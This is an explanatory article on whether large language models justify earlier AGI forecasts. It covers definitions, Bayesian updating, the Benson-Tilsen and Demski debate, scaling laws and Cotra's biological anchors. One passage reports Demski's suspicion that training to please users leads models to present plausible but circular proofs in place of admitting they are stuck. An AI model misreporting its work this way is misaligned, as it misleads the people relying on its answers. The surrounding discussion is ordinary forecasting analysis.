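# Should today's large language models shorten expectations about when AGI arrives?

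## What it means for a language model to change an AGI forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can, including finding new ideas. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns to predict text and is then usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. LLMs now do much that people once thought would require general intelligence, and most forecasters expect AGI sooner than they did in 2020. The median date on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. The researchers say LLMs drafted most of the review's text,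 which they then checked. People disagree about how much of the change in forecasts LLMs justify.

### How developers make a language model

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of making an LLM, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network, most of it written by people. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would have given the actual next word a higher probability. After enough repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts, styles of argument and much practical know-how, because all of these help predict the next word.

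A model at this stage only continues text, and it may continue a request without fulfilling it. So developers train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that the second network scores highly.

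Since about 2024, developers have added a third kind of training, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, writing out its reasoning. A program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with fellow AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski describes these stages as setting successively higher limits on what a model can do. Pretraining can at best teach a model to do whatever people can produce a lot of data for. Human feedback raises the limit to what people can recognise as better, though in practice somewhat less, since the second network learns their judgement imperfectly. Training on checkable tasks raises it again, because no person has to write or judge the solution.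 This training directly covers only problems whose answers a program can score, so performance on other problems depends on how well the model generalises.

Developers also connect models to tools. Software runs the commands a model writes, such as a web search or a piece of code, and adds the results to the model's input. The model's weights ordinarily stay fixed meanwhile, so it retains what it learns during a task only while that information remains in its input or in notes the software saves.

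### Three meanings of AGI

Benson-Tilsen, the chief proponent of the view that LLMs should shorten expectations only somewhat, has a demanding definition of AGI. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he reserves the term for something that affects the world in the way humanity did, by developing methods for working things out, using them to learn a great deal else, and learning from that how to build powerful things. He wouldn't apply it to a narrow program that discovered how to manufacture with atomic precision by searching through arrangements of atoms, even though such a program might transform the world or end it.

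Other definitions are based on jobs. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with human performance in 2025 and can cost at most five times as much as human labour. This bar is high because it covers scientists and mathematicians. But a system could meet it while falling short on up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and the rare work of forming a new concept could fall in that tenth.

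A third family of definitions concerns AI research itself. Sarma and colleagues list one called recursive self-improvement, in which a system can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development, and so speed up the development of its successors. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the group's Automated Coder milestone as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone arrives, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The last milestone, which the group equates with AGI, is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

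The same evidence can move some of these dates a lot and others very little. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on software engineering problems that would take a person years to decades, provided the solutions are easy to check and require little new thinking. At 90% reliability, the forecast task length is far shorter, more like hours or days. If the forecast comes true, the Automated Coder is plainly closer. A system that outperforms lawyers, teachers and managers is perhaps somewhat closer, though little of their work can be checked automatically. Benson-Tilsen's date should hardly move, because the forecast covers only tasks that need few new ideas.

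Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the "full automation of labor", though the two sound much the same.

Forecasts can also differ in how far a system must have spread before AGI counts as having arrived. Sarma and colleagues separate the first appearance of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide use, and both from measurable effects on the economy or national security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster than that, but a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could still both be right.

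### A timeline is a distribution

In AI forecasting, a "timeline" is a probability distribution over the date of some milestone, although people often quote it as a single year. That year is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord shows how much a single year leaves out. He uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

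Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, but the lopsided shape is typical. AGI can't arrive in the past, but many things could delay it, so the distribution peaks near the present and has a long tail of later dates. The forecast Benson-Tilsen made in 2023 also had a tail, because he thought civilisation might collapse or AGI might be "really really hard to make". He put the median at about 2075, with a 3% to 10% chance in the first 10 to 15 years. He wrote that he would have given those early years even less probability if not for the chance that his own model of the problem was wrong. He and Kokotajlo disagree sharply, but each gives some probability to the years the other favours.

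Medians can mislead in another way. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. News of an expert median of 2050 sounds like an even chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying the two figures gives about 40%, and the even chance comes only in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since medians of separate answers don't strictly multiply.)

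Many forecasts also carry a condition that people omit when they repeat them. The AI Futures Project now states that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it down. Previously, some of the group's members had assumed one thing while its documents implied another. It chose this condition because it thinks a forecast of what is technically possible is more informative than one that includes guesses about politics. The choice is reasonable, but it means the dates aren't straightforward predictions of when AGI will arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), writing that timelines get longer if companies or governments limit the pace. Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, included a small chance of a long, coordinated halt in the tail of his forecast. His median and the AI Futures Project's would therefore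 differ a little even if they agreed on every technical question.

### How a result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that new evidence calls for. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if that hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by some date, which is odds of 1 to 4. A new model then does something that was twice as probable if AGI will arrive by that date as if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds double to 1 to 2, and the probability rises from 20% to 33%.

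If the result had been equally likely on both views, the ratio would have been 1 and the forecast would have stayed at 20%. Even an impressive result supports one view only to the extent that it was less likely on the other. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of search engines in a comment under his essay. They greatly expanded what a computer could display, so that a few keystrokes could bring up a very good poem on a machine that had never produced one. Anyone who knew that a person had written the poem and the machine had only found it had no reason to expect AGI sooner. "Computers can now do X" is therefore an incomplete argument until someone adds how likely X was on the other view. The example doesn't show whether LLMs are evidence that AGI is closer, because the two sides disagree about whether LLMs resemble search engines in this respect.

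The rule works best when people commit beforehand to what evidence would change their forecasts. Benson-Tilsen was reluctant to name a single test, partly because he expected someone to pass it in a way that missed his point. When commenters pressed him, he said his dates would move substantially closer if a model made new concepts at about the quality and rate of a human scientist, in a field that needs them. That would be unlikely if his view were right, so observing it would carry a large likelihood ratio.

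Forecasters also shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out. Someone who already expects next month's news to shorten their timeline has reason to shorten it today. Mowshowitz made this complaint about many of his peers in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had just published a report on AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and a number of prominent people moved their dates sharply earlier. He asked what they had expected such a report to show, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He thought much of the movement was a late response to old evidence. That seems fair for anyone who already believed the companies, but outside confirmation was new evidence for anyone who didn't.

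### Evidence about AGI and causes of AGI

The discussion so far has treated language models as evidence, since their abilities may reveal how hard AGI is to build. But the models can also speed up or delay AGI, regardless of what they reveal about its difficulty. Arguments about timelines often conflate these two roles. In his debate with Demski, Benson-Tilsen complains that people who are confident of AGI soon leave a premise unstated, and he offers several candidates. One is that models have succeeded at more and more novel tasks and will continue to do so. Another is that present systems aren't very creative but don't need to be, because they will help human researchers develop creative AI within a couple of years. The first premise treats LLMs as evidence of what this line of research can produce, while the second could hold even if LLMs could never be developed into AGI themselves.

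The simplest causal route is money. Revenue from LLM products pays for more researchers and computing hardware, some of which would be useful to a quite different approach. In 2023, Benson-Tilsen wrote that his median date for AGI would have been later if he had thought an "AI winter" (a period in which funding and interest dry up) was more likely, but LLMs already looked able to make a lot of money. LLMs therefore kept his forecast earlier than it would otherwise have been, regardless of whether they understand anything.

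Revenue can both fund research and serve as evidence of what models can do, and these two roles are easy to confuse. The AI Futures Project uses the leading company's revenue as a rough gauge of how capable its models are, and extrapolates from it to the Automated Coder. Both uses are legitimate, but a forecaster who hears that revenue has grown tenfold has to ask separately how much this adds to what tests had already shown about the models' abilities, and how much extra research the money will buy.

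The other main way a language model can change an AGI forecast is by helping with research. According to Mother Jones's summary in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's report found that AI development at Anthropic, judged by scores on well-specified tests, is now very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If it is right, the work remaining before AGI will take less time, at least where the models can help with it. But a doubled pace on well-specified tests is little help in estimating how much work remains.

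Some effects of LLMs could delay AGI. Benson-Tilsen suspected in 2023 that LLMs were drawing people away from the original thinking about intelligence that he believes AGI requires. He therefore thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2037 than in 2027, because by then the existing approach would have reached its limits and some of those people would have turned to other ideas. Capable models could also delay AGI by frightening companies or governments into slowing down. A forecast that assumes progress at full speed excludes this second kind of delay.

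## The argument that language models should shorten expectations only somewhat

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen grants that today's LLMs are scary and should somewhat shorten people's expectations about when AGI arrives. But he disputes that AGI must be near because LLMs can do a wide range of things. His reasons mostly concern how much a performance reveals about whatever produced it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, from July 2025, he defended those reasons against Demski, who at first thought AGI was more likely than not by about 2030 and ended up putting the probability at around 30%.

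### How many ideas are missing

Benson-Tilsen uses "conceptual AGI" for the view that people will first build AGI by combining significant ideas about intelligence. His examples include probability distributions, universal computation and gradient descent (the method developers use to adjust a network's weights). Few people ever have such an idea, and many of the ideas have to come in sequence because each depends on earlier ones. He believes, though "not super strongly", that some are still missing.

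His numbers from 2023 reflect this. He gave 3% to 10% to the first 10 to 15 years and 40% to 45% to the following 45 years or so. That is between 0.2% and 1% a year in the first period and just under 1% a year in the second. He called his estimates "butt-numbers" and wrote that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI needs.

He also suggested that a proper model could start with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long a given number of events take to happen if they arrive at random, one after another, at a steady average rate. Suppose a needed idea turns up once a decade on average. If only one is missing, the chance of having it within ten years is 63%. If three are missing, the chance of having all three by then is 8%, and for five it is under half a percent. A forecaster who thinks these cases equally likely should average them, which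 gives 24%, nearly all of it from the case where only one is missing. The rate is invented, but the exercise shows that a forecaster needs some confidence that AGI isn't one idea away to give a probability as low as Benson-Tilsen's.

This view also explains why rapid growth in computing power changes his expectations so little. The number of people thinking originally about intelligence has grown much more slowly.

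### What he thinks language models lack

Benson-Tilsen describes an LLM's concepts as fixed and partial. A model can combine them in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, within some range. A person who meets an unfamiliar problem can also stretch or rebuild a concept until it fits, but Benson-Tilsen thinks a trained LLM can't. He therefore expects the model to reach a point where it fails to recognise or use a new analogy well before people would.

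Part of this is true because a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Demski agreed that in this sense a trained LLM has only crystallised intelligence, the psychologists' term for stored knowledge and skill, and lacks fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems. But a reasoning model also writes out its working, and it can develop ideas there that its weights don't contain. Demski expects that a model trained on harder and harder theorems will eventually have to invent abstractions as it writes, because stored tactics won't be enough. The Second Thoughts newsletter post *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* questions the related and common claim that LLMs need many examples in training but can pick up a new idea from a few examples in their input.

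Benson-Tilsen also thinks an LLM's concepts are mostly "in the data", which he admits is vague. When he described things LLMs couldn't do, people who thought LLMs were nearly AGI would reply that those things weren't in the training data, and he took this as agreement. But anyone can attribute a success to the data after the fact. He has suggested a cleaner but expensive experiment. Developers would remove everything about angular momentum from the training text, keep the material on momentum and rotation, and see whether the model could answer questions about angular momentum after a few examples and some time to think.

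*Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (Columbia News, 2026) describes an easier check, in which mathematicians gave leading LLMs ten research problems whose solutions they had kept off the internet. The models couldn't copy the answers, but they could still assemble them from published techniques. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, the security expert Schneier (2026) sorts recent AI results in mathematics into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and novel applications of known techniques. Benson-Tilsen can call most of this recombination. But Demski also expected recombination to come first, so these results do little to decide between their views.

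Benson-Tilsen also claims that LLMs have low sample efficiency. More training gives them more partial concepts, but they need far more examples than a person would. He thinks this would remain true even if training never stopped, as long as the method and architecture stayed similar. Developers could refute this empirical claim by building a model that learned as much as people do from as little text. He gives little argument in the essay for why a learner that needs so much data couldn't keep improving without limit. In a later comment, he wrote that he might explain this more if he rewrote the essay.

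All of this leads to his main claim, that LLMs lack strong generators of understanding, his term for whatever lets a mind form and rework concepts. His example in the debate was that children work out the concept of a chair largely for themselves and then learn which word goes with it. He calls an idea reached this way "originary", even if someone else had it first. If LLMs instead get their concepts by absorbing an enormous amount of human writing, their abilities are weak evidence that anyone knows how to build something that would keep improving after that writing ran out.

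### A broken inference and a missing update

Someone who talks sensibly about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, can probably also recognise the same structure in a new setting, or add a property to an object and have some sense of what would then be true of it. Benson-Tilsen calls this having "intuitive physics" about the objects. Listeners can reliably infer this ability from what the person says because people have hardly any other way to produce such sentences.

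He argues that the inference fails for LLMs because they do have another way. Developers have optimised them for tasks that are quick, easy to score and well supplied with examples. The activities that would best reveal generators of understanding take a long time, are hard to score and leave few examples. These activities are also harder to describe, so people forget to ask about them. In a comment that Willison (2025) republished, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, gave a similar list of obstacles that stop AI from doing high-quality mathematics research on its own, including long-term planning, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Litt added that some of them might be solved soon.

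People can check whether the inference fails by changing a problem slightly and seeing whether the model still seems to understand it. Demski had done this informally. He could use an LLM as an interactive textbook on category theory and find no flaw in its explanations, but when he asked it to apply the ideas in a somewhat new way, it made basic mistakes. When he asked it to prove a new theorem, it usually gave a plausible argument that, somewhere in the middle, assumed what it was meant to prove. Newer models made the same error in places that were harder to spot.

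Benson-Tilsen attributes these failures to a lack of understanding. Demski suspected that the second failure came largely from training that rewards a model for giving people what they ask for, so that it produces a clever argument instead of reporting that it is stuck. If he was right, better training should have fixed much of the problem without any new idea about intelligence. He hadn't yet tried the category theory questions on reasoning models, and by 2026 AI systems were producing valid new results, including a disproof of the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in geometry. These results favour Demski's explanation of the bad proofs. They are weaker evidence that a model has a mathematician's intuitive physics, since a search through known techniques can also produce a valid proof.

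Someone who sees an LLM hold a fluent conversation rightly concludes that people have built something surprisingly general. According to Benson-Tilsen, they should also conclude that fluent conversation takes less general intelligence than they had thought, but people usually skip this step.

Some invented numbers show how the two steps combine. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that conversation requires general intelligence and, independently, gives a new system a 5% chance of having it. A generally intelligent system would certainly be able to converse. If conversation doesn't require general intelligence, a system without it has a 30% chance of being able to converse. The system then converses fluently. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has general intelligence rises from 5% to 47%, while the chance that conversation requires general intelligence falls from 80% to 37%. Next the system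 makes a mistake that a generally intelligent system would make only one time in ten and any other system would always make. The chance that the system has general intelligence drops to 8%, and the chance that conversation requires it drops to 6%. The forecaster is now slightly more confident than at the start that the system has general intelligence, and much less confident that conversation is a good test of it, which is roughly Benson-Tilsen's position.

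The result depends on how strong the mistakes are as evidence. If a generally intelligent system at an early stage would make them six times in ten, the first figure falls only to 34%. Demski accepted "something like" the missing update, because he had expected conversational fluency to come with much more actual understanding. But he also took seriously the possibility that an early system would make such mistakes, and his shorter timeline rests on a scenario in which there is no missing update. In that scenario, current models resemble the first aeroplanes, and the understanding he had expected would still come, but later than the fluency.

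The missing update is also easy to overuse. If every success shows that the task was easier than it looked, no success can ever count in a model's favour. Demski worried about this, comparing it to "god of the gaps" reasoning, in which people keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't yet do. Benson-Tilsen guards against this charge by saying in advance what would surprise him. His list of things LLMs probably wouldn't do in the next few years included producing mathematical concepts as good as those of human mathematicians and doing insightful science on their own.

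He has mostly stuck to this. In a comment from December 2025 or later, someone asked whether LLMs had changed his mind by solving open problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. "Very little / hard to evaluate", he answered, because proving something new is a much broader category than inventing a concept that mathematicians then want to use. He said he'd be alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from LLMs' reasoning and building theory on them. But he added that this too might be possible without much progress towards general intelligence, which makes it harder to hold him to the prediction.

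### Why removing the obstacles might not be enough

Benson-Tilsen often hears that researchers have removed the obstacles between existing systems and AGI, so AGI could come at any time. He calls this the "no blockers" intuition. It would make sense from someone who had a design for AGI and had been waiting for one part, but the people who say it generally don't have a design. A bridge needs more than the absence of obstacles to stay up, and most computer programs don't start acquiring new abilities without limit.

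Kokotajlo objected that things that grow often succeed unless something blocks them, and gave the example of farmers, who bred better animals without knowing how heredity works. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders choose among animals that evolution has already optimised, whereas AI developers start from scratch. If developers were selecting among modified copies of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner. Others argue that with so many researchers trying, somebody will find whatever is missing. Benson-Tilsen answers that they may be right, but that they are counting understanding people will have later as if people had it now.

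The breeding example can also be used against him. An LLM has something like the breeder's stock to draw on, since human writing is full of ideas that people spent centuries improving. He answers that the writing records the ideas but leaves out most of the thinking that produced them. Mathematicians tidy their proofs and rarely describe the false starts, or the hunches that led them to abandon an approach. Demski agreed that nobody can recover the inner workings of a person's mind from their writing, but he thought LLMs could still learn enough of these habits of thought.

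Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks weakens Benson-Tilsen's answer somewhat, because the model learns from its own false starts. He pointed out that such training still works mostly on short tasks. Evolution, by contrast, could favour a small change to the brain that helped only over twenty years of learning. He would therefore expect AI systems to be strong at tasks they can practise quickly and weak at slower kinds of thinking, and Demski agreed about this imbalance.

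Some people have a similar intuition that "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning, self-play or AI that does AI research. In self-play, a program improves by competing against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way, and because a program can always play more games against itself, people hoped that self-play would let AI learn without limit. Benson-Tilsen notes that evolution and children's play also involve something like self-play, in a far richer form, so having one useful version of an idea doesn't mean having the powerful, general version.

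On this view, new ingredients will bring real gains, but those gains will stop short of AGI. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which developers began using widely after he wrote the essay, fits this prediction so far. It brought large improvements in mathematics and programming, and people are still arguing about what is missing. But the prediction will keep looking right until some ingredient turns out to be the last one needed, so its past success is little evidence about whether the next ingredient will be the last.

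### Demski's ladder

Demski began with a simple extrapolation. He rated GPT-1's writing in 2018 at about elementary-school level, GPT-2's in 2019 at middle-school level and GPT-3's in 2020 at high-school level. Across all subjects, he rated GPT-4 in 2023 at roughly undergraduate level and Claude 3 Opus a year later at graduate-student level. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level.

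Benson-Tilsen replied that stalling somewhere within the human range would be no coincidence, because people wrote nearly all the data and a system that learns by imitating human writing could well stall there. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

He then relied on the developers' record of changing methods. OpenAI added human feedback and released ChatGPT in November 2022, then released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Each change raised the limit the previous method had imposed. The reasoning model persuaded him that attachment to one approach wouldn't stop the leading companies from finding another when returns diminished.

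Demski compared himself to someone watching water rise behind a dam, first by fractions of an inch and now by feet. Benson-Tilsen replied that the recent surge came from a second dam upstream, the stock of human data, whose gates were now fully open, so the surge was a poor guide to what would follow. He also compared the argument to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and predicting one that could pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but only after people invented engines. Demski broadly agreed. Both men therefore expect progress to depend on new methods, but they disagree about whether the next ones will be about as hard to find as the last two or much harder.

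To show how high the ceiling on LLMs' abilities might be, Demski borrowed the idea of the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. No human expert could match a system that had all of it. A commenter pointed out that the deductive closure of the axioms of set theory alone would contain every provable theorem in mathematics, and Demski accepted that his definition needed a limit on computation. With that limit, the height of the ceiling depends on how much an LLM can work out with the computation it has, which the definition doesn't settle. Even if the ceiling is high, LLMs may not get near it quickly.

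He also proposed an "inductive closure", which adds whatever one could infer from patterns in existing knowledge. He cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in which, by his account, a model that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed piece of code could sometimes write the code, so it had learned something not stated in its training data. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only connected a concept it already had to a new name. To him, this was like a child learning the word "chair" after forming the concept, which is the important part.

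### Learning from as much text as a person

The debate's most direct evidence on sample efficiency comes from BabyLM, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as people learn language from. By Demski's account, entrants matched GPT-2's command of language by adjusting the architecture and training on the same text more times. He had previously thought that networks of this type couldn't represent concepts the way people do, and so had to memorise many cases where a person would learn one general rule. If that were true, even GPT-2's level should have been out of reach with so little text.

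Benson-Tilsen responded that the BabyLM models were much worse than current ones, so he didn't see the point. Demski answered that the entrants had small budgets, and that a company making the same effort on a large scale might plausibly reach GPT-4's level or higher. He thought companies hadn't made that effort because adding more data was easier.

BabyLM is good evidence against the strong claim that these networks can't learn language from as much text as a human gets. It is much weaker evidence that they could learn everything else from that much text, since no entrant came close to a modern model. Benson-Tilsen's prediction is about that harder task. He first wrote that LLMs probably wouldn't soon match current ones using 300 times less training data, and later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times. He meant that a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person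 has read by age 40 wouldn't perform as well as the leading LLMs. If that person has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, the model would train on 2 billion words, while leading models train on trillions.

He said in advance that training a small model on the internal activity of a large one would not count as using little data, because the large model would already have done the learning. Even a success without this shortcut would change his view only "somewhat". When a commenter pressed him on BabyLM, he called sample efficiency a sideline and said that models creating interesting new concepts would count for much more. So even if Demski were right about data, most of their disagreement would remain.

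### Whack-a-mole, and getting help with it

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended an earlier live discussion between the two men, gave a more general reason for doubt. In debates about AI safety, an optimist may have an answer to each danger a pessimist names but none for dangers nobody has thought of. Bagiński thought that Demski, similarly, could suggest a fix for each known shortcoming of LLMs but should expect others that no one had yet described.

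Demski replied that capability research is much more forgiving than safety research. In safety, the first mistake with a superintelligent system could be fatal, but researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and retry as often as they like. Bagiński answered in the comments that if all the shortcomings have a common source, fixing them one at a time may never reach it, or may take far too long, even if researchers can keep trying. Unlimited retries would show that researchers succeed eventually, but Demski was claiming that they had a good chance of succeeding by 2030.

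Demski's second reply was that LLMs only have to become good enough at programming and working independently to speed up AI research, which can then deal with their remaining weaknesses. He thinks the slow work of turning ideas into working systems has long held the field back. A professor's idea for a thinking machine might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, people could try every neglected idea and learn from the results, even if the AI contributed no ideas of its own.

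Benson-Tilsen accepted that LLMs could speed up the research that leads to AGI, but he doubted that they would more than double its pace. He thought AGI needed ideas that were still missing, and that ten times as much free time would not help someone find them ten times faster. Most people never have such an idea, he said, and a genius might have several. He also didn't think companies like OpenAI were working on the right problems: "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" Demski asked why AGI should depend on such rare insights, when a programmer can often make an algorithm ten times faster by finding a few improvements. Much AI progress so far had come from scaling up and from many smaller advances, and he saw no reason to rule out the rest coming the same way.

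Evidence since the debate has favoured Demski on this point. Redwood Research now gives a bit less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, about double its earlier estimate, after seeing how well models handle very large software tasks that are easy to check. But Benson-Tilsen had already said that progress of this general kind wouldn't surprise him. Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, had argued that the best reason to doubt short timelines was how badly LLMs pursued goals over time. Claude had run a vending-machine business worse than a high-school student would, and Wyeth said he'd change his mind if models could complete realistic software tasks that take people more than 8 to 16 hours. Benson-Tilsen disagreed. He expected further reinforcement learning to fix much of this weakness, and didn't think that would be much evidence about whether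 AGI was close.

### Where the two forecasts ended up

Demski lowered his estimate when he tried to describe the next few years step by step. Developers had been finding a major new training method about once every two years, which left time for only one or two more before AI assistants would have to start making a real difference. So for AGI to arrive by 2030, either one or two new methods would have to be enough to produce assistants capable of major innovation, or scaling alone would have to do so before the money ran out around 2028. He had already given scaling alone no more than a 10% chance by 2030, so most of his 30% must come from new methods and the help AI gives researchers in using them.

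He also expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030 if it hadn't arrived by then, because spending on computing can't keep growing so fast and because failure would be evidence against the whole approach. Benson-Tilsen found such a sharp fall hard to justify, because new resources and new ideas both take an unpredictable amount of time to produce results, which should spread the probability over many more years.

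His own estimate for 2030 was under 4% in the debate and between 0.5% and 1% in the comments. He argued that general intelligence probably needs several ideas and that there is no strong evidence that people have most of them. He concluded that forecasters should be fairly uncertain about the date and spread their probability over a long period.

But an uninformed forecast would be higher than Benson-Tilsen's 1%. A common rule of thumb for someone with no idea of the right timescale is that if something hasn't happened in *n* years of trying, the chance that it happens in the next *m* years is about *m*/(*n* + *m*). AI researchers held their founding workshop in 1956, 69 years before the debate, so the rule gives about 7% for the five years to 2030. To justify 1% instead, Benson-Tilsen needs to be fairly confident that important ideas are missing, but in 2023 he made that claim "not super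 strongly".

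## Forecasts built on computing power

Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagree about how many ideas are missing, and nobody knows how to count them. Computing power is much easier to measure, and in 2020 it became a serious basis for forecasting when AGI will arrive. Researchers had found that language models improve predictably when developers train them with more computing power.

### What the scaling laws predict

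An LLM's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Researchers take the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss means better predictions. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of training text and the amount of computation:

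L(X) = (X₀ / X)^α

L is the loss, X is any one of the three quantities, and X₀ and α are constants the researchers fitted to their measurements. They found α to be about 0.076 for weights, 0.095 for text and 0.05 for computation. The formula holds for each quantity only while the other two aren't in short supply.

These exponents are small, so improvement takes a lot of computation. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. But the improvement is regular enough to predict. Patel (2023) points out in *Will scaling work?* that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation.

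OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months after Kaplan's paper. It had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and its training took about 3 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers use to measure computation. GPT-3 could translate a sentence or do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its input, though nobody had trained it specifically for either. The scaling laws didn't predict these particular abilities. A network can lower its average loss by learning spelling, dates or arithmetic, and the average doesn't show which of these it has learned.

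Forecasting a date for AGI therefore also requires an assumption about how much computation the relevant abilities take. In Patel's essay, a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, the sceptic quotes a rough extrapolation suggesting that a model would need about 10^35 FLOP of training to write something as long as a scientific paper that readers couldn't distinguish from human work. The estimate is based on a model's writing becoming harder to tell from a person's as its loss approaches the lowest possible value. The sceptic also doubts that better prediction is progress towards general intelligence at all.

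### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would require. By transformative AI, she meant software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined that impact as making economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

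Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of Cotra's report, splits her calculation into two questions: how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. To estimate the computation needed, Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and weighted them by plausibility.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
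|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
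| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is much too low.

Cotra used the scaling laws in the three horizon anchors, to which she gave most of the weight. She assumed a network with about the brain's processing power and used the laws to estimate how many training examples it would need. She then multiplied that number by the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse. This takes about a second's worth of text for a network that predicts words, but might take months for one that is learning to run a research project. Cotra considered this length the largest uncertainty in her model.

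The extreme anchors also required a lot of judgement. For evolution, she assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. She adjusted the lifetime anchor upwards, partly because things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Without the adjustment, the anchor also implied that some AI systems of the time had a good chance of being transformative, which they plainly weren't.

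To estimate when developers could afford the required computation, Cotra extended trends in spending, prices and algorithms. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years.

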